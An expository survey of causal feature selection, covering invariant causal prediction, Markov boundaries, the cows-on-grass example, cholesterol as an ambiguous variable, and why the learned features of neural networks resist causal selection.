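# Selecting causal features from learned representations

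## Causal features and how they are chosen when the variables are given

Causal feature selection is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to find which variables cause an outcome, among all those that could help predict it. In its classical form, a researcher starts with a table of named variables, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and tries to pick the ones that cause the outcome. The problem is harder with a neural network, which computes its own features from raw data such as pixels, because nobody has named those features or checked that they correspond to anything in the world. Research on the harder problem still uses the vocabulary of the classical one, which also gives some idea of what a correct answer would look like.

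The standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network is trained to classify photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The network reaches a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a sandy beach.

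Such a network turns the pixels into a *representation*, the vector of numbers that the trained model computes from an input and uses for its later computation. One entry of the vector is a *coordinate*, and a weighted sum of entries is a *direction*. A *learned feature* is any quantity computed from the representation and treated as one unit, such as a coordinate or a direction. Suppose that one direction in the cow network rises with the amount of green in the picture. That direction is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the outcome in the training data through a link that can change elsewhere. The correlation is real, since the cows in those photographs do stand on grass, but there is no reason to expect it to hold on a beach.

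The green direction is hard to tell apart from a direction that tracks the animal's shape when all the photographs are pooled. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data in separate *environments*, data sources that share some mechanisms and differ in others. In their example, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, and this difference helps distinguish green from shape. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys this information.

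A *structural causal model* makes "sharing a mechanism" precise. It is a list of equations, one per variable, of the form X := f(PA(X), U). PA(X), the *parents* of X, are its direct causes, and U is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, which must contain no cycles. An *intervention* sets a variable to some value, or changes its equation, and leaves the other equations alone. For example, moving a cow from the meadow to the beach is an intervention on the background that leaves the species unchanged. A *causal variable* is a quantity in the process that someone could change by itself in this way, with definite effects. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) distinguishes do-interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value, from noise interventions, which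 only scale or shift its noise. It also allows for interventions that disturb many variables at once, as when knocking out one gene has side effects on others.

### Two meanings of "causal feature"

The phrase "causal feature" has two easily confused senses. A feature may represent a cause of the outcome in the world, or it may drive the model's output. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference. It measures a feature's effect in the world as an intervention effect, E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], which is the average difference in the outcome Y between setting the feature to +1 and setting it to −1, after rescaling the feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures the feature's effect on the model with SHAP importance, a standard score of how much each input contributes to a fitted model's predictions.

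They compare a feature's importance to a model predicting Y with the effect on Y of intervening on that feature, using five tiny structural causal models. A direct cause of Y scores high on both. A feature that Y causes has high importance but no effect on Y, and the same is true of a *collider*, a variable that Y and some other variable both cause. A feature that only shares a cause with Y has no effect on Y, and it has low importance if the shared cause is among the model's inputs. In a chain, X1 → X2 → Y, changing X1 changes Y considerably, but X1 has low importance because it adds nothing once the model has X2.

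Researchers usually measure how a feature inside a network influences the output by *ablation*, which means deleting the feature and recording what changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), for example, takes ten features of a language model that respond to particular names and ablates each one on prompts where its preferred name plays a set role. This is a valid way to measure a feature's causal effect on the model, but it doesn't show that the feature represents a cause of the outcome. Deleting the green direction from the cow network changes the network's answers, so that direction is a cause of the answers, even though repainting the pasture would not change whether the animal is a cow. It is clearer to reserve *causal feature* for a feature that represents a cause of the outcome, and to call a feature that affects the network's answers a "driver of the model's output".

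The feature that defines a label may well be an effect of the label, and a method that keeps only causes may then discard it. People who build benchmarks for spurious correlations call this feature the *core feature*. For the cows it is body shape, and whether shape causes the label depends on what the outcome is. If the outcome is the word an annotator typed after looking at the photograph, shape is among its causes. If the outcome is the species, shape is an effect, since being a cow gives the animal that shape. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, count body shape as the causal feature in their version of the example. A clearer case is a doctor predicting an illness from its symptoms, which the illness causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective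 on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use this case to argue that a predictor restricted to causes can discard important information.

### The Markov boundary and the direct causes

Suppose the relevant quantities have already been measured. Gu and colleagues set up the cow problem this way, with one column each for body shape, background colour, and the temperature or time at which the picture was taken. Which columns should a predictor use?

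If conditions stay fixed, the features to choose are the outcome's *Markov boundary*, which consists of its parents, its children, and the children's other parents. Once these values are known, the outcome is statistically independent of every other column. In the cow example, the background is a child of the species, and the country is another parent of the background. Arjovsky (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, mentions Goa, where a larger share of cows stand on beaches than in Britain. The country alone might not help predict the species, but it belongs in the set because it changes how much a sandy background counts against "cow".

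The survey *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) credits Koller and Sahami with bringing the idea into feature selection in 1996. The boundary is unique under *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that it is optimal. Write R(S) for the lowest average squared error that any predictor can reach from the columns S, and B for the boundary. Then

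R(S) = R(B) + E[(E[Y | X_B] − E[Y | X_S])²].

The added term is never negative, and under their assumptions it is zero only if S contains all of B, so no set of columns does better than the boundary B and any set that leaves out part of it does worse.

In theory, a model trained on the full table predicts as well as one trained on the Markov boundary alone, so the boundary helps only when data are limited. In a linear regression on n rows, each superfluous column adds roughly σ²/n to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Wan and colleagues measured the boundary's advantage on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 columns and 1,000 rows each. Giving the learner the true boundary cut the error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every column, and by 2% for LASSO, which already drops columns. The algorithms that estimate the boundary from data ran out of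 computing budget at 200 columns or earlier, below the sizes where the boundary helps most. The estimated sets rarely beat the full table, with ridge regression the main exception. Leaving out a true member of the boundary also raised the error more than including a useless column.

The Markov boundary is also defined for fixed conditions. Wan and colleagues assume that one graph governs both training and test data. Grass is a child of the species, so it is inside the boundary, and an algorithm that recovered the boundary perfectly would return this spurious feature. *Causal Markov Boundaries* (2021) explains that the boundary is the best set for observational data, but after an intervention the best set is the boundary in the altered graph, which may differ.

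The distribution of an outcome Y given its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables, including those causes. This is because Y has its own equation, Y := f(PA(Y), U), where PA(Y) are its direct causes and U is noise, and the distribution can change only if an intervention changes that equation or its noise. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) includes this invariance in its definition of a causal model. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) uses the term *modularity* for the assumption that no environment intervenes on the equation of Y.

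The relationship between Y and one of its children can change under intervention, unlike the relationship between Y and the full set of its direct causes. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of Y given the child depends on the distribution of the child given Y, which an intervention on the child changes. Indirect causes have the same problem because they affect Y through intermediate variables, and an intervention on one of those breaks the link. Peters and colleagues point out that even a set of direct causes can have this problem if it is incomplete.

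Researchers disagree about whether selecting causal features helps on real tabular data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. They classified the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, they classified education and former smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and hypertension as *anti-causal*, meaning an effect of the outcome. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were more accurate than predictors that used only causes, both in the training domain and in the new one. Adding the anti-causal features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

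Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. Under the theory, the direct causes minimise the worst error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Real domains seldom differ that much.

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of these datasets and found that several of the supposed causes had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many of the other features hardly shifted. They argue that either the features were wrongly sorted into causal and non-causal or there were hidden causes. In a small simulation they add, the outcome depends on one causal feature and, through a coefficient s, on a group of non-causal ones. The predictor using all features does better when s = 1 in both training and testing, but the one using only the causal feature does better when s changes to −1 in testing.

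That diagnosis is convincing but hard to apply to a real dataset, where one can rarely check that every cause is included or know in advance how much the other variables' links to the target will change. Choosing only the direct causes protects against such changes, but it can lose a lot of accuracy. Gu and colleagues imagine one environment where 95% of the animals appear on their usual background and another where 70% do. An invariant predictor drops the background because the share varies. That is the right choice if the share falls to zero in the next environment, but it loses accuracy if the share stays above one half.

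### Invariant causal prediction

If direct causes give a stable relation, searching for stable relations may find the direct causes. Peters and colleagues' method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), is based on this idea. Their basic version assumes a linear relation, Y = μ + Xγ + ε, in which only the columns in some unknown set S* have non-zero coefficients. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the columns in S*. The columns may have any distribution in each environment. In a linear structural causal model, the parents of Y form such a set, provided no environment intervenes on Y.

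The method has three steps.

1. Take every subset S of the columns, including the empty one, and test whether the relation between S and Y is the same in all environments. The quicker of their two tests fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the errors of that regression have the same mean and the same variance in each environment as in the others.
2. Discard each subset that fails the test at a chosen level α, say 5%.
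3. Return the columns that appear in every surviving subset.

The guarantee comes from the intersection in the last step. Several subsets may pass the test, and we cannot tell from the data which of them is the true S*. But S* is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S* passes, the intersection of all the passing subsets lies inside it. The output therefore contains no false cause with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so no correction for the many other tests is necessary.

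ICP's guarantee limits false selections, but the method may still miss causes. With a single environment it selects no variables, because the empty set always passes the invariance test. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP could find with unlimited data. The user doesn't need to know which variables the environments disturbed, but the causes ICP can find depend heavily on which ones they were. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can recover all the parents of Y if every other variable receives its own intervention, and in some graphs one intervention on the right parent is enough. An intervention on a descendant of Y only rules out that descendant.

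Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction (ICP) on yeast, using expression levels for 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. To check a proposed cause, they looked at whether the target's activity had moved into the outer tails of its usual range in a held-out strain without that gene. Of the eight cause-target pairs that ICP proposed and they could check, six were correct, compared with about 9.2% for random guessing. The top eight pairs from rival methods contained one or two correct ones. Eight pairs is a small sample, and the result depends on requiring that at least one subset of genes fit the data well. When they relaxed that requirement, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, still far above chance.

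### An example with two variables

Arjovsky's thesis contains an example small enough to work through by hand:

- X1 is normal with mean m and variance 1.
- Y = X1 + noise.
- X2 = bY + noise.

Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 causes Y and X2 is an effect of Y, so X1 corresponds to the animal and X2 to the grass. There are two training environments, with m = 1 and b = 10 in the first, and m = 2 and b = 20 in the second.

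With two columns there are four subsets. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, because X1 has coefficient 1 in the equation for Y. Regressing Y on X2 alone, which Arjovsky does without an intercept, gives b(m² + 2) / (b²(m² + 2) + 1). This is roughly 1/b, and b differs between the environments. When both columns are used, X1 and X2/b can be treated as noisy measurements of Y with error variances 1 and 1/b². The best combination weights each measurement by its precision, which gives a coefficient of 1/(1 + b²) on X1 and b/(1 + b²) on X2.

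| Columns used | m = 1, b = 10 | m = 2, b = 20 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | mean of Y is 1 | mean of Y is 2 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.010 and 0.099 | 0.002 and 0.050 | no |

Only the subset containing X1 alone survives, so the intersection is X1, the correct answer.

Ordinary regression on both columns would have put nearly all the weight on X2, because adding X2 greatly reduces the error. X1 alone leaves a squared error of 1, the variance of the noise in Y. X1 and X2 together leave 1/(1 + b²), about 0.01 in one environment and 0.0025 in the other. But when the two-column predictor from the environment with b = 10 is applied where m = 1 and b = −10, its expected squared error is just under 12, while the predictor based on X1 still has an error of 1.

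ICP needs the shift in m to select X1. Arjovsky's thesis has an earlier version of the example in which X1 has mean 0 in both environments and only b changes. The distribution of Y is then the same in both, so the empty set passes the test along with {X1}. ICP returns only the variables common to every set that passes, so it returns none here, even though X1 still causes Y. Intervening on an effect of Y shows that it is not a parent, but separating the full set of parents from its subsets requires intervening on the parents, as *What Environment Invariance Identifies* also stresses.

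### What the method costs

One of the three drawbacks of ICP that Arjovsky lists is computing time. Every additional column doubles the number of subsets, and d columns require on the order of 2^d · d³ operations. When Peters and colleagues applied ICP to the school careers of 4,739 American pupils, 13 attributes gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed the invariance test. Thirty columns would give more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the size of the subsets, or first shortening the list of columns with an ordinary regression method. On the yeast data they did both, with ten candidate genes per target and at most three genes in a subset.

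These shortcuts help if there are few true causes and the initial screening keeps them. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP, which is thought unlikely. Their faster estimator needs extra conditions on how the variables relate to one another.

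Another drawback is that a mildly wrong model can make the tests reject every candidate set. The true set of causes passes only if its regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the coefficient of Y on its cause is 1 in both environments, but the noise in Y has a larger variance in one of them. A test for equal error distributions then rejects the true cause, even though its effect on Y is the same in both environments. A slight curve in a relation that the model assumes is linear can have the same effect, and more data make the rejection more certain.

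Peters and colleagues see an advantage in this, because if all subsets fail, the output is empty and contains no false causes. They also consider the case in which the true set fails and a wrong one passes. Under some further assumptions, a set containing only direct or indirect causes of Y then passes too, so the output excludes effects of Y. This is reasonable for someone who wants a list of established causes, but an empty list is useless to someone who needs a working predictor.

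Arjovsky considers ICP's most important drawback to be that it selects among observed variables, which must therefore be nodes of the causal graph. In the yeast data they plausibly are, since an experimenter can change a gene's activity. The pixels of a photograph are not, because a cow can stand on the left or on the right, near or far, and no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label. It is not even clear what a causal graph between pixels would be. ICP fails in the same way on the small example if each column holds a blend of X1 and X2, because then none of the four subsets passes. Arjovsky's response, invariant risk minimization, looks for a function of the inputs that has a stable relation to the outcome, rather than a subset of them.

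## Why selection is harder when the features are learned

Neural networks compute functions of their inputs as a matter of course, so an obvious plan is to train one, treat each coordinate of its representation as a column in a table, and run a classical selection method on that table. The argument that this plan can fail has five premises:

1. Training does not fix the coordinates of a representation.
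2. Choosing a subset of coordinates works only if some subset carries the cause without the spurious variable.
3. A learned feature may not be something that anyone can intervene on.
4. Training has already fitted the features to the data that the selection method would use.
5. Nobody has a list of the true variables to check against, and nobody knows in advance how large a feature should be.

Some of this is algebra and holds for every network, but the rest depends on the network, the data and the question, and may be false in a given case.

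### Many representations, one set of predictions

A network's prediction is w(Φ(x)), where Φ turns the input x into the representation and w is the *readout*, the last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction. Let Ψ be any invertible function of the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that

w ∘ Φ = (w ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ Φ),

where the function on the right of each ∘ acts first. The right-hand side describes another network, with a different representation, whose readout undoes Ψ and then does what the old readout did. The two networks agree on every input. They therefore have the same error on any dataset, and no labelled example can count in favour of one over the other.

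The readout is usually linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. Multiplying the representation by any invertible matrix A and the weights by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves this sum unchanged. A network can therefore make the same predictions with different coordinates, but the result of selecting a subset depends on which coordinates it uses.

In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives the example of recording each person's height + weight and height − weight instead of height and weight. Both pairs contain the same information, since either can be converted into the other. Spirtes sees little reason to choose the sum and difference, particularly for physical systems with a well-developed theory. But psychologists cannot be sure that extraversion isn't a mixture of several traits, and brain-imaging researchers who group thousands of tiny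 regions into larger ones may have combined regions with different functions. The problem is worse for a network's coordinates because they have no theory or convention behind them.

Real training may leave less freedom than the algebra allows. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, report a result by Roeder and colleagues that when classifiers have at least as many classes as there are underlying variables, networks that start from different random weights learn representations that differ only by a linear map. The architecture can narrow the choice further. Many networks apply a function to each coordinate separately just before the readout, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and these networks cannot produce most rotated versions of their own representations.

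These restrictions don't help much with finding causes, because a linear map is enough to mix a cause with a spurious variable in every coordinate. The common training penalty on the squared size of the readout's weights does not prevent this, because a rotation leaves that size unchanged. Even coordinates that every training run reproduces could all be mixtures. Ahuja and colleagues state that ordinary training gives no guarantee of recovering the true underlying variables. They get a guarantee by requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent and by making assumptions about the data, including that the true variables are independent. The cow photographs would not meet that assumption, because the animal and the grass are correlated.

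So the equation is a mathematical fact, but how much freedom a particular architecture and training procedure leave is an empirical matter.

### The two-variable example, mixed

In the earlier example, X1 has mean m and causes Y, and X2 = bY + noise is an effect of Y. With m = 1 and b = 10 in one environment and m = 2 and b = 20 in the other, invariant causal prediction picks out X1. Now suppose that a network's representation has these two coordinates instead:

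- H1 = (X1 + X2)/√2
- H2 = (X1 − X2)/√2

H1 and H2 keep all the information in X1 and X2, because X1 = (H1 + H2)/√2 and X2 = (H1 − H2)/√2. In the first environment, the average of H1·Y is (2 + 30)/√2, or 22.6, and the average of H1² is (2 + 40 + 301)/2, or 171.5. Regressing Y on H1, again without an intercept, therefore gives a coefficient of 22.6/171.5, or 0.132. The other entries are calculated the same way.

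| Coordinates used | m = 1, b = 10 | m = 2, b = 20 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | mean of Y is 1 | mean of Y is 2 | no |
| H1 | 0.132 | 0.068 | no |
| H2 | −0.151 | −0.074 | no |
| H1 and H2 | 0.077 and −0.063 | 0.037 and −0.034 | no |

Every subset fails, so the method returns nothing, even though the causal relations have not changed. The subset with both coordinates contains X1, but the least-squares weights do not isolate it, because also using X2 lowers the error in each environment.

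Even slight mixing can make an exact stability test reject a feature that would be good enough for most purposes. Suppose that one coordinate is X1 + 0.01·X2, a nearly pure copy of the cause. Its coefficient is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.856 in the second, so a stability test with enough data will reject it. But it predicts quite well. When fitted where b = 10 and applied where b = −10, with m = 1 in both, it has a squared error of 1.24, compared with 1 for X1 itself and almost 12 for the two-variable predictor.

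Subset selection can work only if some subset of the features is free of the spurious variable. A given network may or may not have such a subset, though it could happen to keep the animal and the grass in separate coordinates.

### Searching for a direction

The mixed example also suggests searching over directions instead of subsets, because the direction (H1 + H2)/√2 equals X1 exactly and its coefficient is 1 in both environments. Retraining only the readout amounts to such a search, and it often works well when the new data break the spurious link.

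Two coordinates have four subsets but infinitely many directions. This adds computing time, but the bigger problem is how many wrong candidates can pass a test for equal coefficients across environments. For example, X1 is 0.707·H1 + 0.707·H2. The direction 0.684·H1 + 0.731·H2 equals X1 − X2/30, and its coefficient is also the same in both environments, at 0.999. A third environment, with m = 1 and b = 30, excludes this direction because its coefficient there is −0.999, while that of X1 is still 1.

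With only two environments, one could also compare the errors. X1 − X2/30 has squared errors of 2 and 5, while X1 has an error of 1 in each environment, so preferring the more accurate candidate would give the right answer here. It would give the wrong answer if X1 had mean 0 in both environments and the variance of the noise in Y were 4 instead of 1. The direction X1 + 0.0137·X2 would then be stable, with a coefficient of 1.23 in both environments, and more accurate than X1, with squared errors of 2.9 and 2.1 against 4 and 4. Requiring equal errors in the two environments would exclude this direction, but, as before, it would also reject the true cause if the noise in Y varies.

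More environments remove the false candidates, and Arjovsky and colleagues calculate how many are needed in a linear setting. If the observed data are a d-dimensional mixture of stable and spurious variables and the method keeps r independent directions, the theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments, different enough that none is redundant. For a single direction, that is about 2d − 1, or three for the two-coordinate example and 1,023 for a representation with 512 coordinates. Keeping more directions lowers the number.

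Arjovsky and colleagues call this count pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspect that in such problems a representation can match across two environments only if it has extracted the cause. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations. The count is therefore a theoretical worst case, and how many environments a real problem needs is an open question.

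### Raising total cholesterol

If the search produces a stable direction that is a mixture, changing that direction may have no definite effect on the outcome. Total cholesterol is the usual example.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers once thought total blood cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. In the standard simplified account, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Different diets changed the two in different proportions.

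In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give an example with invented numbers, in which HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high. The probability of heart disease is 0.4 if both are low, 0.1 if only HDL is high, 0.8 if only LDL is high, and 0.3 if both are high. Total cholesterol is "Medium" when exactly one of them is high, so an instruction to set it to Medium leads to a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which one is high. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so the same instruction can help or harm. Among people whose total is already Medium, the rate is 0.61, which matches neither result. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would give a single rate for whichever method the doctors used.

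Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, work through a continuous version. LDL and HDL vary independently with variance 1, and the average heart-disease score is 2·LDL − HDL. A model fitted only to their total predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by ½. If a share a of the rise is LDL and the rest is HDL, the true change is 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1, which ranges from −1 to 2. The model's prediction is correct only when the rise is split evenly between LDL and HDL.

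*Metabolic Memory in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that one class of drugs raised HDL cholesterol substantially, with no benefit that researchers could attribute to the rise. Genetic evidence also counts against the amount of HDL cholesterol being a cause. Even if HDL does nothing, a one-unit rise in the total changes the score by 2a, which still depends on how the rise came about.

A coordinate such as H1 has the same defect. In the environment with b = 10, raising H1 by one unit through X1 raises Y by about 0.13, but raising it through X2 leaves Y unchanged because X2 is only an effect. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes from the cholesterol case that any intervention on a high-level variable has to work through the low-level variables that people can control.

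Some mixtures have definite effects. In a variant by Spirtes and Scheines, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for a Medium total however it arises, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, remains ambiguous. Whether a learned feature's effect is ambiguous therefore depends on the case and can differ between outcomes.

Researchers can always overwrite a learned feature's value inside the network, but this, like ablation, measures only the feature's effect on the model's output. It does not show what action in the world would change that value.

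### What counts as an intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a more general result about this gap between models and actions, which they introduce with a dialogue. One person believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. A colleague does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. The first person replies that the colleague must have intervened on A as well. If that reply is always allowed, an action counts as an intervention on B only when the result matches the prediction. No experiment can then refute any causal model that fits the ordinary data, even one with the arrows reversed.

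They list several reasonable-looking requirements for matching actions to interventions and prove that any rule satisfying all of them is circular in this way. Avoiding the circularity means giving up a requirement. One option is to insist that every action changes a single variable, but then a sensible model fails as soon as some action changes two. Another is to count only the simplest action that produces the desired value, which requires a measure of simplicity.

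In one example, a figure stands at one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and positions 2, 4 and 6 give −1. If the figure chooses at random, the left side (positions 1 to 3) yields +1 two times out of three. The effect of going left depends on which action counts as simplest. If it is the least specific one, the figure picks evenly among the three left positions and still gets +1 two times out of three. If it is the one with the fewest steps, the figure always goes to position 2, which is nearest, and the reward is always −1. The feature "side" therefore has a definite effect on the reward only after we define "simplest".

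Laboratory practice usually settles such questions for familiar quantities without anyone noticing. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that any common-sense agreement exists for learned variables. That seems right, because nobody has a protocol for changing only the 217th coordinate of a representation.

### The problem of variable choice

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, treats this as a general problem. Many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system when the researcher describes it with different variables. Woodward's working assumption is that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and he defends several criteria for choosing.

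Spirtes shows how much depends on the choice of variables. Take two particles on a line with independent positions P1 and P2, and redescribe them as C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and no third variable causes both. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so changing one old variable changes both new ones. Likewise, changing only one new variable requires changing both old ones. To lower C from 7 to 4 while D stays at 8, someone has to move the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

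The causal graph changes too. Spirtes applies the same redescription to a system in which A causes B, with B = 3A + noise. In the new variables, C and D depend on each other. The classical methods assume there are no such loops. The "direct causes" that invariant causal prediction looks for are therefore direct only relative to a particular list of variables.

For the particles, there is a good case that the list of positions is the right one, since the particles are in different places and changing C alone means acting on both at once in a coordinated way. Spirtes grants this but denies that the same argument settles other cases. Predictions about an intervention hold even if the intervention happens by accident. Laws and medicines often change several things together, and it would not be surprising if one drug changed only LDL while another changed total cholesterol and left the difference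 between LDL and HDL unchanged. Inflation and national income do not have separate locations, so the argument does not apply to them.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses the view, held by Woodward and many other researchers, that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. This condition is not sufficient. Dong thinks "Is X a cause?" is a poor question, and prefers to ask whether a particular study should use X as a cause, given its aims and the available data. This is sound advice for learned features. Someone who asks whether a direction in the cow network is causal has to specify for which outcome and through which changes to the scene or the photograph.

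### Selecting on the data that shaped the features

Training adjusts a network's features until they predict the labels of the training examples, whereas a measurement such as blood pressure stays the same whatever the researcher hopes to predict. Any score computed on the training examples therefore overstates how useful the learned features are.

The overstatement can be large. A linear readout fitted to 512 coordinates of pure noise on 1,000 examples will, on average, explain about 51% of the variance of the outcome in those examples and none in new ones. Coordinates that training has shaped to fit the labels can appear even more predictive.

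Comparing environments does not show whether a network relies on non-causal features if the network fits its training labels perfectly. Its output then equals the label on every training example, so the relation between the two is the same in every environment, and a stability test passes whatever features the network uses. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction has the same weakness because it assumes that the features were not learned from the data used to test them.

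This can benefit spurious features in particular. Arjovsky notes that a cow's body shape always goes with the label and green pasture does not, so ordinary training on unlimited photographs from a single country would favour shape. The failure comes from limited data, especially when a network has more parameters than there are examples. Such a network can classify most of the photographs by colour and memorise the few cows on sand, so relying on green does not increase its training error.

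Selecting features on photographs that the network has not trained on removes the overstatement, and would show that green fails on cows that stand on sand. It does not help when the spurious feature is the better predictor in the available environments. In the two-variable example, X2 predicts Y far more accurately than X1 in both environments, so fresh data from those environments would favour X2 however much there was. The analyst needs data in which the link between the spurious feature and the label is weaker or reversed. Whether such data exist depends on the application, which makes this premise the easiest of the five to escape in practice.

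### No list to check against

A classical study can be wrong about which columns in its dataset are causes, but everyone agrees on what the columns are. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given. Raw data such as pixels do not come with these variables.

Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. In one set of experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues scramble known causes and effects with a known matrix, train on the scrambled data, and then undo the scrambling to compare the learned weights with the true ones. Photographs have no known matrix to undo, so success on synthetic data does not show which feature of an image classifier is the right one.

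Another reply is that a list is unnecessary if interventions come out as predicted. This is the better answer, and experimenters judge ordinary variables the same way. But it still requires a decision about which actions count as changing the feature. Jørgensen and colleagues hold that any experimental refutation of a causal model depends on such a decision.

It is also unclear how large a unit to select. A causal variable might match one coordinate, one direction, or a *subspace*, meaning all the weighted sums of several directions. For example, a network could store the angle θ at which a cow is facing as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). No single direction in that plane determines the angle, because different angles can give the same value along it. The two numbers together determine it, as do the coordinates along any rotated pair of axes in the same plane. A method that scores directions one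 at a time would find several that are partly informative, but would not show that they belong together.

Stability across environments does not determine how many dimensions a representation should have either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the same stable linear predictor can come from a representation with one dimension or more. Schölkopf and colleagues say the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. A farmer counting animals in photographs may need only "cow", while a vet checking the same photographs for lameness needs the position of each leg.

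## Ways in which learned features fail to match causal variables

Even if the farmer and the vet have each decided which variables matter to them, the network's features can fail to match those variables in at least five ways. A later selection step can repair only some of these failures.

| Mismatch | What it means | In the cow network |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No feature encodes the variable | Nothing responds to the animal's shape |
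| Mixed | One feature responds to several variables | One coordinate rises with shape and with grass |
| Merged | Two variables share one feature, and nothing else records the difference | The network has a feature for "cow on pasture" and none for "cow" |
| Split | Many features each carry part of one variable | Twenty coordinates each respond weakly to shape |
| Inconsistent | Each feature tracks its variable, but the relations between the features differ from those between the variables | An analysis of the features draws an arrow that the real graph lacks |

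One network can show several of these at once.

### Absent variables

A network may never encode a variable if a simpler cue already predicts the label. With binary cross-entropy loss, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.01 once p reaches 0.99. If grass alone gets p to 0.99 on most of a cow classifier's training photographs, those photographs do little to make the network learn the cow's shape. The tendency to fit simple patterns first, and sometimes nothing else, is called *simplicity bias*.

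Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured networks' tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature by joining pairs of images. Each joined image had a handwritten digit from MNIST beside a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class combined a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. After training, shuffling the photographs among the images did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. Four standard image networks behaved this way, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In a synthetic version, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and several complicated cues were always right. The networks still used only the simple cue, and their accuracy stopped at about 95%.

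Shuffling shows what the outputs depend on, but the representation could still encode information about the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images and reports that the networks' top-ranked components generally respond to the photographs.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a network and trained a small classifier, called a decoder, to recover a variable from its representation. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. One half held an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half held a hard cue, which no weighted sum can extract. Even when the hard cue matched the label 90% of the time and the easy cue only 80%, the network relied more on the easy cue. A decoder could recover the hard cue reliably only if the network was using it, and a nonlinear decoder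 did little better. Single digits from the hard half could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, so the representation kept some of the information needed to compute the hard cue, but the network had not combined the digits into that cue.

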